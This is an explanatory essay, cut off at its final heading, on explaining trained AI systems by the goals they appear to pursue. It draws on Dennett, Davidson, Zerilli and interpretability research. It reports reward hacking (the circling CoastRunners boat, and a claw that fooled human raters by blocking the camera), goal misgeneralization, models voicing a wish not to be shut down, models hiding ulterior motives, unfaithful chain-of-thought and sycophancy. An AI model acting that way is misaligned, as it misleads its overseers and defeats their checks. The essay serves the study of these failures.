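# Explaining trained AI systems by the goals they appear to pursue, when those goals are mistaken or harmful

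## Explaining a trained system by its goal, and how the goal can be wrong

A goal-citing explanation accounts for the behaviour of a person, animal or machine by naming the goal it was pursuing. For example, the cat is sitting by the fridge because it wants milk. Philosophers also call this an intentional explanation. People now explain artificial intelligence (AI) systems this way too, saying that a program was trying to win, please its user or avoid replacement. Trained systems are harder to explain this way because nobody writes a goal into them. Developers train a system by encouraging some behaviour and discouraging other behaviour, and someone then watches it and works out what goal it seems to be pursuing. That goal may be harmful or one the developers never wanted, or the observer may have identified the wrong one.

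OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what has become a standard example. The company was using a video game called CoastRunners to measure how well its software learned to race. Most people think the point of the game is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect racing. Their agent (a program that acts in some environment, here by steering a boat) found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way along the track and did not finish the race, but it scored on average 20 percent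 higher than human players.

The obvious explanation for why the boat kept circling is that it was after the targets. This is a good explanation, even though nobody at OpenAI wanted the boat to have that goal. It accounts for the timing of the laps, and for the fires and wrong-way driving, which would be baffling if the boat were trying to win. The explanation that the boat was trying to win and drove badly is false, although it names the goal the designers had in mind. The phrase "a mistaken goal" can mean either a bad goal, correctly identified, or a goal wrongly attributed to the system, so the two are easy to confuse.

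### What training produces

Training produces a policy: a rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation. A neural network holds the policy in the form of a great many adjustable numbers, and no human fills them in by hand. In reinforcement learning, the method behind the boat, designers write a reward function, which assigns a number to what happens after each action. The system acts, the rewards come in, and an algorithm nudges the network's numbers so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. Write π for the policy and r₁, r₂ and so on up to r_T for the rewards over one run of the game. The algorithm then searches for a π that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

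J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

This formula includes a policy and rewards, but no term for a goal. Once training is over, the policy can act without further reward, so it would be wrong to picture the reward function as steering the finished system from inside.

Circling beat racing because a circling boat could keep earning points for as long as the run lasted. Suppose, as a simplification, that each target is worth k points, a racer hits N targets once each on the way to the finish, and a circling boat hits three targets on each lap of the lagoon, which takes τ seconds. The racer earns Nk points in total. A boat that circles for T seconds earns about 3kT/τ, which exceeds the racer's score once T is greater than Nτ/3. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, analysed the targets as a "shaping" reward, an interim reward that helps a system learn a task whose real reward comes late. Shaping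 rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means that the designers give every position in the game a value and reward the boat only with the change in value at each step. If later rewards count as much as early ones, any loop back to the starting position then earns nothing because the gains and losses cancel, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave new points on every lap.

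The systems behind current chatbots go through more stages of training than the boat did, though reinforcement learning is still one of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers first "pre-train" a model on a vast quantity of text, images and other data, which gives it a broad base of information. They then refine it in "post-training", partly by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The rewards may follow human preferences or come from checking answers to mathematics and programming problems. Users of an AI agent then give it their own goals in plain language. Because a goal can come from more places, an observer has more possible goals to cite when explaining what the system does.

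### Four things that can come apart

The intended objective is what the designers wanted the system to achieve. The training objective is the reward that training actually scored, or the loss (a measure of error) where training uses no rewards. The learned goal is the end, if any, that the trained system pursues. The attributed goal is the end that an observer infers and cites in an explanation. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes only the task the designer wants, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. Explaining a system by its goal takes more terms, because what a system does is different from the goal it pursues, and an observer can be wrong about that goal.

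OpenAI's intended objective for the boat was to finish the race, but the training objective was the score. The learned goal was probably to hit targets, though "to get points" fits the same laps equally well. An observer who says the boat was after the targets is right, or nearly right, about its goal. The only large gap is between the intended objective and the training objective.

That gap is called misspecification. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines a reward function as misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match the designer's actual preferences. When a system gains high reward by exploiting the mismatch, the paper calls this reward hacking. OpenAI traced the problem to the difficulty of capturing exactly what people want, which leads designers to use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure.

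Having humans judge the behaviour directly removes the crudest mismatches but not all of them. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a policy to grab a ball with a claw. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the human supervisors rewarded it. The supervisors had in effect wrongly explained the policy's behaviour by the goal of grasping the ball, and their rewards carried that error into training.

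A similar gap between what people ask for and what they mean appears in recent systems that take instructions in words. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts as a risk an agent doing what a request literally says but not what the person intended. It also cites a benchmark on which leading models could recognise that they were violating a constraint and go ahead anyway.

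*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that goal misgeneralization can happen even when nothing is wrong with the reward. The system learns a goal that fits the training objective during training but departs from it in new situations. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy game in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so picking up a key was always useful. When the researchers made keys outnumber boxes, the agent went on competently collecting keys, most of which it could no longer use. Better-known experiments with a coin and a maze follow the same pattern. Ngo and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that, other things equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal goes with reward. A wrong goal may go with reward just as consistently as the right one until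 something in the world changes.

They contrast this with capability misgeneralization, in which the system acts incompetently when circumstances change. Both look like failure to the designer, so telling them apart requires a description that cites the system's goal. The difference matters in practice. A system might plan by using one component to predict the results of its actions and another to estimate how much reward those results would bring. Better predictions should fix simple incompetence, but if the reward estimate is wrong, they can make matters worse, because the system plans more skilfully towards the wrong goal.

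Misattribution is a mistake by the person explaining the system, who names a goal that the system is not pursuing. Someone who saw the boat ram its rivals and concluded that it was trying to sink them would have made this mistake. Goal misgeneralization makes the mistake very easy to make. A designer who watched the agent with the keys during training would naturally have said that it wanted to open boxes, and would have correctly predicted its behaviour there every time.

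The errors can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a developer can specify the goal badly and the system can then generalize badly from it. An observer can also misread the result.

A goal can be mistaken without being harmful. OpenAI called its boat harmless and amusing, even though the reward was misspecified. A system can also faithfully learn a harmful goal that somebody intended it to have, in which case nothing has gone wrong between designer, training, system and observer. The word "misaligned" blurs the distinction between mistaken and harmful goals. Ngo and colleagues define a misaligned goal as one that conflicts with widespread human preferences about AI behaviour, such as honesty and harmlessness. By that definition, a chatbot that obediently helps a swindler is misaligned, even though it behaves exactly as the swindler intended.

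| Case | Where the gap lies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | The training objective differs from the intended objective | A phone company wants its system to solve callers' problems, rewards it for short calls, and gets a system that hangs up |
| Goal misgeneralization | The learned goal fits the training objective in training and departs from it in new situations | A delivery robot earns reward only at the right address. In training every right address had a blue door, and in a new town it takes parcels to blue doors |
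| Misattribution | The attributed goal differs from the learned goal | A cleaning robot goes to the window every afternoon. Its owner says that it likes the sun, but it is going after the dust that blows in |
| Harmful goal, no error | Nowhere | A swindler trains a chatbot to talk pensioners out of their savings. It learns to do so, and the police describe its goal correctly |

All this assumes that a trained system has a learned goal and that an observer can be right or wrong about it. Not everyone accepts that, and the dispute goes back to an argument about chess.

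### Dennett's chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) distinguished three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer.

Taking the physical stance means predicting what a computer will do from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the energy that enters it through its circuits until it prints a move. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice, except when something breaks. For example, one can predict that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

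Someone taking the design stance ignores the physics and predicts a machine's behavior from how its parts are designed to work. If they know a game-playing machine's program, they can work out its reply to any move by following the instructions, provided nothing malfunctions. Most everyday predictions about machines work this way. Dennett (1981) observes in *True Believers* that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires physics.

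By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from how they were built. A human opponent could still use the intentional stance, which means treating the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and asking what the best move would be given its goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules, and the information it has. Dennett acknowledged that such predictions are precarious. They fail if the machine's design has a weakness, or if the opponent has misjudged its goals or how it weighs them. Still, they came true often enough to be useful when no other method was manageable. He regarded the choice of stance as practical, so the same person could use the intentional stance to play the computer, the design stance to redesign it, and the physical stance to repair it. He thought it was a mistake to worry about whether the computer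 "really" has desires, because the calculation comes out the same whatever we call the beliefs and desires we ascribe to it.

Someone playing against the chess computer in Dennett's example can infer its goals from the rules of chess, because programmers built it to win. An observer who inferred the CoastRunners boat's goal from the rules of its game in the same way would have expected it to race. The procedure in *True Believers* has the same problem, because the observer starts by attributing the desires that a system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Dennett adds that bizarre or detrimental desires need a special story. For the boat, that story is the scoring rule, and an observer who knows the rule can directly infer that the boat is pursuing the targets rather than a win. An observer of a newly trained large model may have no such story.

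Observers also risk inventing a goal to fit the behavior. Dennett notes that when an intentional prediction fails, people first adjust their view of what the agent knows or how it weighs its goals, and only later doubt that it is rational. With enough of these adjustments, they can fit a goal to anything. According to Dennett, the psychologist B. F. Skinner suspected for this reason that all such claims are empty. The claim about the boat can at least be tested by moving the three targets to another part of the lagoon, though OpenAI did not report trying this. A boat that was after targets should follow them, while a boat that had merely acquired a habit of turning in that spot should not.

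### What a cited goal is worth

We can explain what a system did by saying it had a certain goal, even when that goal is one nobody wanted, a harmful one, or the wrong one altogether. Four views of what makes such an explanation good differ on what we learn from it.

The first view, Dennett's, is that a goal explains a system's behaviour if attributing the goal to the system predicts that behaviour. The second is that the model must also contain some representation of the goal and use it to choose what to do. The third is that a trained system's goal depends on what training selected the policy for. The fourth is that talk of goals misleads people about trained systems, and that an account of the training, mechanism and circumstances would help them understand more.

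If someone removed the three targets and the boat kept circling the empty lagoon, the explanation "it was after the targets" would fail on the first view. Someone who held the second view would want to look inside the network before deciding. On the third, the boat may still be after the targets and failing to get them. Defenders of the fourth would say that what the boat was after was a bad question from the start.

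## The view that a goal explains if it predicts behaviour

On Dennett's view, "the boat was after the targets" explains the boat's laps of the lagoon if it lets people predict what the boat will do. This can seem too weak a test, since a falling barometer predicts rain but doesn't explain it. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) responded to this objection by asking what it takes for a pattern to really exist in data, starting with a case much simpler than a mind.

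### Goals as compressed descriptions

He printed six rectangles of dots, each with ten rows of ninety. The same program produced all six. It printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on across each row to make five black bars, then added a different amount of random noise to each rectangle. The bars are almost perfect in one rectangle, speckled but easy to see in others, and completely erased by the noise in the last.

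Anyone can send one of these pictures by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). A nearly clean picture can be described more briefly as ten black, ten white, repeating, except for dots 57, 88 and a few others. Dennett took his definition of randomness from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin: a series is random if nothing shorter than the full list will reproduce it. He concluded that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

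Standard information theory puts a figure on the saving. Suppose that a rule takes L bits to state and gets a fraction p of the dots wrong. The rule plus its corrections then costs about

L + 900 × H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The corrections take about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong and about 730 if one in four is wrong, which still leaves a saving if the rule is short. If half the dots are wrong, the corrections alone take 900 bits, so the rule saves nothing.

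A goal can be justified in the same way, if it shortens the description of what a system does. Suppose a log records every turn the boat made in one run. "It steers for whichever target is about to reappear" replaces most of the log, and a few crashes can be listed as exceptions. "It is trying to win" needs an exception on almost every lap. Excuses also add to the length of the description, which helps with Skinner's worry, because a goal that needs as many excuses as there are actions does not shorten the description. Dennett observes that people defending a failed interpretation can end up with absurd stories, such as that a woman did not believe the gun was loaded because she mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil.

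Dennett's most elaborate example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, which is played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two "on" neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and every other cell turns off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid, so anyone patient enough to apply it can predict everything without error. A big enough arrangement of cells can in principle work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess, though by one estimate a machine of this kind would need ten trillion cells on a screen three kilometres across. An observer who guesses that it is playing chess can work out its likely next move in their head. Anyone else has to calculate trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Every cell is visible, so "it is trying to achieve checkmate" cannot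 refer to something extra hidden behind the cells. Dennett holds that it still picks out a real pattern in them, because an observer who relies on it will predict the machine's moves successfully.

Pushing a barometer's needle down will not bring on a storm. Dennett thinks the patterns we describe with beliefs and desires do pass this sort of test. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its colour or lettering will matter less than changing whether passers-by can understand it. On his account, anyone who has found such a pattern has found a cause, which experimenters can check in the ordinary way by varying one thing at a time. Moving the boat's targets would be such an experiment.

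The behaviour of almost anything fits some goal. Dennett's example is a lectern, which could be described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This goal correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but everyone could already predict that without it.

Explaining behaviour by a goal helps most when the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it. In another of Dennett's examples, a woman answers the telephone, checks that her caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. An eavesdropper can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian physicist who knew nothing about desires could make the same prediction only by calculating every stop and turn on the way. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* attributes the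 advantage of goal explanations to the way they group behaviour. Saying that an animal moved because it wanted food groups the movement with other things the animal does to get food, and a chemical explanation would miss what they have in common.

The view also attributes beliefs to systems, because their information can be out of date. Suppose the boat's input from the screen froze while the game continued, and someone then moved the targets. An observer who knew only the boat's goal would predict that it would go to the new locations. One who also tracked what the boat could have detected would predict that it would keep going to the old ones, and would be correct if the view is right.

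### Zerilli on decisions made by machines

Dennett was mainly defending the way we talk about people. In *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2022), the philosopher John Zerilli applied Dennett's view to neural networks that help decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis or parole. Researchers in "explainable AI" produce simplified accounts of what such networks do, and critics object that these accounts are neither complete nor faithful to the networks' actual calculations. Zerilli thinks many of them are still good enough for judging whether a decision was justified. He argues that in many cases an explanation is sufficient for this if it is given in terms of beliefs and desires, or something close to them, and tracks the system's behaviour.

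Zerilli points out that these machines make decisions human officials used to make, and that we don't examine a judge's brain to explain a sentence. If we can assess a lenient sentence once we know that the judge believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him, he argues, the same kind of explanation should be enough for a machine unless there is some special reason against it. He adds that brains and neural networks are opaque in the same way, since each works through a great many simultaneous interactions that can't be described more simply. However, engineers can rerun a network with one input changed, which no court can do with a judge, so it may be fair to ask more of the machine. Zerilli does allow that the peculiarities of a particular system can outweigh the presumption in favour of this kind of explanation.

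Zerilli then argues that the two features are worth having for their own sake. The first makes explanations brief. If a council banned tall buildings, residents would learn more from hearing that it wanted to protect local recreation grounds and believed the ban would do so than from seeing scans of its members' brains during the vote. The second lets us test an explanation by predicting from it, because if certain factors really produced a decision, the same factors should produce it again. Zerilli asks for predictions that are significantly better than chance, including on inputs new to the system, and no worse than those we can make from the reasons human officials give. He admits that this last standard may be low, because nobody knows how well officials' stated reasons predict what they do.

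Dennett would not count prediction alone as explanation. Someone with a perfect copy of a network could predict all its outputs and still have no idea why it produced them. The copy is like the full list of dots in *Real Patterns*, which reproduces an image exactly without identifying the pattern in it.

Zerilli calls his use of "belief" analogical, meaning that something plays the part in our interpretation of the machine that a belief plays in our interpretation of a person. This does not require the network to have beliefs literally, but he does not regard the word as a mere figure of speech either. One of his examples is a network that scores prisoners for their risk of reoffending, using eighty facts about each. These facts are its beliefs about the current case, much as a chess computer has beliefs about where the pieces are. The network also has general beliefs that it acquired in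 training, which are hard to extract, so Zerilli makes some up for illustration. An offender is high risk if the offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness and the offender is over 21. Too many past episodes also mean high risk, and good behaviour means low risk. Anyone who knows these rules can predict that the network will rate a well-behaved first offender of 18, with an offence in category 7, as low risk.

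A list this short, with only a couple of simple beliefs, can predict surprisingly well. Zerilli cites research by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid on a risk tool used in the United States, which he says uses 137 variables. They found that age and number of previous convictions alone predicted reoffending about as accurately as the tool did. This does not show that the tool's own scores follow from those two facts, although Zerilli suggests that it does. A short list can also be enough to contest a decision. A prisoner who discovered that a tool associated Hispanic heritage with criminality could legally challenge its score without knowing anything else about how it worked.

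Zerilli's neatest example is a classifier that researchers trained to tell wolves from huskies. The wolves in its training pictures generally had snow behind them and the huskies did not. Using a technique called LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around a single case, the researchers showed that the classifier was relying on the snow. In Zerilli's terms, it believed that snow meant a wolf and found snow in the picture, so it concluded that the animal was a wolf. This explains a bad decision well because it predicts that a husky in snow will be classified as a wolf, and anyone can see that the reason is worthless, since snow is no part of being a wolf. Zerilli adds that such an explanation does not itself justify anything and only helps someone who knows the subject to judge the decision.

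Zerilli puts the classifier's mistake in its beliefs and leaves it with the goal its designers intended, to pick out wolves. One could just as well say that its goal was to pick out snow and that it did this very well. Both accounts predict the same output for every photograph, so prediction gives no reason to prefer either. They would make different predictions about a system that could learn from its mistakes while keeping its goal. On learning that snow is not a reliable sign of wolves, such a system should change how it classifies photographs if its goal was to pick out wolves, but not if its goal was to pick out snow.

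Zerilli also lists cases that call for a deeper explanation, in terms of how the system works. The most obvious is when a belief-and-desire explanation predicts badly. He suggests that we should expect fuller explanations of simpler systems, because a very simple system hardly makes decisions at all and the details of how it works are easy to give.

Gaps in our own knowledge are another reason to investigate a system further. One system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. Hospitals had probably been treating these patients more aggressively, but a doctor who knew only that the system "believed" asthma was associated with recovery could not tell whether to trust its advice. Sometimes nobody can explain the correlation, and then even a detailed account of the system may not show whether its recommendation was sound.

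Finally, engineers who want to repair or improve a system need to know how it works. Attributing a goal to the system can still help them decide where to start. Once OpenAI's researchers could see that the boat was pursuing the targets, they had good reason to examine the scoring before the steering.

### Systems that lack the goal they ought to have

The predictive view applies to harmful goals as well as good ones. A chatbot that is trying to rob pensioners may be as predictable as one that is trying to help them, and "it wants their savings" then explains what it does. But Dennett's method for predicting behaviour starts with the desires a thing ought to have. This is fairly safe with people because, as Dennett argues, evolution has shaped them to want roughly what they ought to want. A machine gets its purpose from its designers, so the method will by default attribute to it the objective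 they intended, which will be correct only if training went well.

The same default turns up in discussions of chatbots. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the most capable language model, recommends Dennett's stance as the best tool for explaining what these models do. It holds that a model's goal depends on the task it is assigned and, in a broader sense, is to model text, both of which people set it to do. Yet the essay also mentions that models given certain prompts have expressed a desire not to be shut down, which an observer would hardly have predicted from either goal. A reader commented that the stronger rival to Dennett's stance is to treat the training process as the designer, as biologists do with evolution. This gives a better first guess for the boat, since training rewarded hitting targets. It would not help much with the agent that collected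 keys, because training rewarded opening boxes and the agent learned to pursue keys anyway.

Dennett's defenders can reply that the recipe supplies only a first guess. According to *True Believers*, a system has a given belief because that belief is part of the interpretation that best predicts the system's behaviour, and the same account can be given of desires. An observer whose predictions fail should therefore revise the goal, and such revisions will eventually remove the recipe's bias.

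How quickly evidence outweighs an observer's initial belief depends on what the observer sees. Suppose someone watching the agent with the keys initially thinks the agent is 99 times as likely to want open boxes as to want keys. While boxes outnumber keys, both goals predict the same moves, so even a million runs will leave the odds at 99 to 1. Once keys outnumber boxes, the agent can collect keys it doesn't need. If each needless key is three times as likely when the agent wants keys for their own sake, the odds in favour of boxes after n needless keys are 99/3ⁿ, which drops below 1 at the fifth key.

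So the reply works only after the agent has done something surprising. That matters little if the first surprise is five wasted keys, but if it is a serious crime, an observer would want to have known the right goal beforehand. Zerilli's demand that an explanation should predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs does imply that "it wants to open boxes" was a poor explanation even in training, but nobody could have discovered that by watching the training.

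Zerilli is also fairly tolerant of explanations that name the wrong factor. He imagines a parole model that has no information about race but uses age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. He says that explaining the model's scores by race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted them accurately. That seems right as long as the correlation holds. Someone who used the explanation in a town where race and criminal history were unrelated would get the scores wrong and would have had no warning.

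### Ulterior motives and rare cases

Goals add surprisingly little to the explanations in Zerilli's own examples. He says that a risk tool wants to assign risk scores, and concedes that this is close to saying that it wants to do what it does. He keeps the goal because beliefs alone predict nothing. Knowing what a parole officer believes about reoffending will not tell us what she will do unless we also know that she aims to judge prisoners fairly and accurately. If she instead has an undisclosed connection with a prisoner and stands to gain from his release, her decisions will be baffling until we learn her real motive.

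Zerilli writes that machine learning systems "do not have such ulterior motives, of course", and that they are not sophisticated enough to deceive. He was writing only about supervised systems, which learn from examples labelled with the right answer, and the premise is reasonable for a network that only scores prisoners. Researchers have since trained language models to have ulterior motives, which are objectives that the models conceal when asked.

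Without that premise, predictive accuracy is less reassuring. If the corrupt officer handles 200 cases and bends the rules in one, "She wants to judge accurately" may predict the other 199 perfectly. That explanation would be 99.5 percent accurate, but it would fail in the only case that would prompt an inquiry.

Dennett argues that if two interpretations of a person predict her equally well overall, there may be no deeper fact about which one captures her real beliefs and desires. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, whose interpretations of a woman called Ella differ in detail but both predict her well over the years. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. Dennett denies that her suicide would show that Brown understood her better, though it seems obvious that it would. Jones can put his failure down to noise, just as Brown did when he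 was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster.

This is hard to accept for someone trying to explain a harmful act, since two otherwise equal accounts may disagree about that very act. Dennett does say that the choice between a simple, error-prone pattern and a more complicated, accurate one can depend on how dangerous errors are. An observer of a powerful system therefore has good reason to prefer the interpretation that predicts disasters, even if it does worse on the lobster. But that reason is one of prudence, and it does not make the interpretation any truer of the system.

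Some of Dennett's readers accepted this. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), a set of notes from the archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, holds that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is a mistake to expect them to give a definite answer in every possible state of the world. Millhouse (2021), by contrast, proposed asking how difficult it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. He argued that a short program is enough to do this when the pattern is really there, and he took this to support a stronger realism than Dennett's. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected more directly that beliefs and desires are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain. On his view, we would decide between Brown and Jones by finding out what was in Ella's head.

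## The view that the goal must be represented inside the model

A goal can fit what someone did without being the reason they did it. The philosopher Donald Davidson made this point central to his essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). *Reasons, actions, and the will* reports that many philosophers were then convinced that a reason could not be a cause, and that Davidson did most to end that consensus. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) recalled one of their arguments, that causes involve general laws, which people discover by induction, whereas we usually know why someone acted without knowing any such law. He agreed that explaining an action by a reason does not require a law, but thought the explanation could still be causal.

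On Davidson's account, as Speaks (2004) explains in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, a reason for acting consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. If a man turns on a light because he wants light, and unknowingly alerts a burglar, he turns on the light intentionally but does not alert the burglar intentionally. But someone can have a reason to do something and still do it for a different reason. Suppose a nephew loves his rich aunt and also hopes to inherit her house. Either would be a good reason to visit her on Sunday. If we say that he went because he loves her, we mean more than that he loves her and went. Davidson saw no good way to explain this "because" except that the reason caused the visit.

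Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a contract is safe to sign, and it correctly warns him about a clause on page 38. The answer is consistent with a wish to help the user, but also with a wish for a high rating, since people tend to rate good advice highly. On Davidson's account, "it wanted to help" explains the answer only if a wish to help produced it. If a wish for a high rating produced it instead, the explanation is false, even though the answer helped the user. The difference will matter when the next user asks about a contract he wrote himself and is proud of, because a warning might help him but earn a low rating.

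*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* disputes Davidson's argument. It argues that someone who thinks reasons are causes must also say that the nephew's love was the stronger of his two motives, and that someone who denies that reasons are causes can say the same. The dispute is then about what makes one motive stronger than another. The causal answer at least has the advantage that engineers can test it in a neural network, by changing one internal state and seeing how much the output changes.

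### From causes to representations

Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter, much like Dennett's, works only from behaviour. Davidson thought this was enough to find someone's reasons, whereas Fodor insisted on looking inside their head.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), give a simple version of this view, in which a system that believes something must have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. A desire also requires an internal state, but with a different role. Fodor required representations to actually affect behaviour, in ways that match ordinary reasoning. If a chatbot wants high ratings and believes that flattery gets them, the two states together should tend to produce flattery.

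Fodor also had to explain what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. A person's concept of a zebra can respond to a painted mule, but only because it responds to zebras, and this dependence makes it a concept of zebras. The same test could apply to a state in the chatbot that becomes active both when users get help and when they give high ratings. If the state responds to help only because help brings ratings, it represents ratings.

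Dennett thought this requirement was too strict. He described a chess programmer who complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was true and would have helped an opponent, but nothing in the program's code stated that aim. Defenders of Fodor can reply that the program had a habit rather than a goal. This seems fair, but by the same reasoning, much of what we call a chatbot's goals may turn out to be habits too.

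The view is easiest to apply to systems that store their goals as text. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses "language agents", programs that store observations, plans and goals as English sentences and use a language model to reason from them. In one experiment, set in a simulated town called Smallville, one agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, which the program used in its planning. The agent met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. To explain the invitations, a researcher can read the goal in the agent's file, and could test that explanation by deleting the goal to see whether the invitations stop. The underlying language model has no such file for any goals it acquired in training.

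### A log of goals and beliefs

Chalmers proposed building the equivalent of that file for systems that do not keep one. His "thought logging" system would take in the computational facts about an AI system and list its propositional attitudes over time. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing that something is so, or wanting or intending it to be so. A simple log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 percent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

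A log that listed only the concepts active in the system would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" might both be active in a system that intends to kill humans and in one that intends not to. The log also has to record the system's attitude to each proposition, since believing that banks often refuse loans to some group is very different from wanting them to.

No log could be complete, because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or only the most important ones. He would also like "reason logging", which links each attitude to the earlier ones that helped produce it. Without those links, a log might list both the contract chatbot's wish to help and its wish for high ratings. Both would fit its answer, and we would still face Davidson's problem of telling which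 one produced it.

Philosophers have two main ideas about how to tell what such states represent. The first is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, as a nerve cell that fires at edges represents edges. The second is that what a state represents depends on its effects, so if strengthening it makes a system seek out cats, it probably represents cats. Chalmers assesses four current methods, most of which rely mainly on one of these ideas.

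Causal tracing relies on the second. Researchers gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They then corrupted its activations (the numbers a network computes as it works) for the tower's name until it stopped giving that answer, and restored them in one place at a time to see where the answer came back. After they altered the layer where this happened, the model put the tower in Rome and advised people who wanted to see it to fly there. The change looks like an edited belief, though a fragile one, because the altered model did not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome.

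Probing relies on the first idea. Researchers train a second, usually simple program called a probe to predict some fact from a network's activations alone. In the best-known case, they trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Their probes could then classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 percent, as Goldstein and Levinstein report.

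Goals are harder to read this way. To train the probes, the researchers had to know what was on each square, which they could check by looking at the board. They have no comparable record of a model's goals, and Chalmers says it is not obvious how to extend probing to goals without independent information about them. Goals also differ from beliefs in when they are present. A belief that a user is pleased should come and go with signs that he is pleased, but a goal of pleasing him can be present whether he is pleased or not. Someone looking for states that vary with users' pleasure is therefore likely to find the model's beliefs about it.

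Sparse auto-encoders are networks that re-describe a model's activations using a very large set of units, few of which are active at once. Researchers can use them without first listing what to look for. Anthropic's researchers applied one with 34 million units, about 100 of them active at a time, to the model Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model talk about the bridge obsessively. Another was active when the model was being sycophantic. That unit may reflect a trait of the model rather than a goal of flattering people, since, as Chalmers points out, one can be sycophantic without even having the concept of sycophancy.

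Perhaps one could find a model's goal by asking the model. Davidson observed that people usually know their own reasons without needing evidence, and many models now write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. Because this text comes in sentences and may mention goals, Chalmers thinks it could, in the best case, serve as a thought log. However, he cites experiments in which models gave false accounts of why they answered as they did, and even an honest account could leave out important attitudes. Researchers have since developed "activation oracles", language models that answer questions in plain English about a network's activations. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, these can uncover misalignment that later training introduced into a model. Researchers could ask an oracle directly about a goal, but they would still need a way to check its answer.

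### Representations that play no part in behaviour

A probe may find something that the model does not use. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine that Othello-GPT stored only the list of moves and never represented the board. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the position from the moves. It would be just as accurate, but the representation of the board would be the probe's rather than the model's. Similarly, a probe that detects "this answer will get a high rating" in a chatbot might just have learned to judge answers itself.

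A probe can find information in a model that the model does not use, so researchers test for use by intervening. In Othello-GPT, they changed the activations so that the probe's output for one square went from black to white, and left everything else alone. The model's moves changed to fit the altered board, which would not have happened if the model did not use that information. Similar edits to maze-solving networks have changed where they go.

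This is good evidence that a state has effects, but it does not show that the state is a goal, because changing a belief changes behaviour too. A desire can also cause behaviour without the agent acting on it. In an example from Davidson, quoted by Speaks, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that he could be if he loosened his grip. This thought unnerves him so much that he loosens it. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not do it intentionally. Davidson's account therefore requires the reason to cause the action in the right way, which is difficult to specify. Davidson at first hoped to state sufficient conditions for intentional action, but later concluded that this was impossible without using the notion of intention itself.

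An engineer who strengthens a state inside a model and gets more flattery may be in a similar position. The model might be flattering people to get high ratings, or the change might just have made flattering words more likely. A better test would be to change what earns high ratings, which is like moving the boat's targets. If raters started to reward bluntness and the model knew it, strengthening a state that represented the goal of high ratings should produce blunt answers.

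### Do language models have stable aims?

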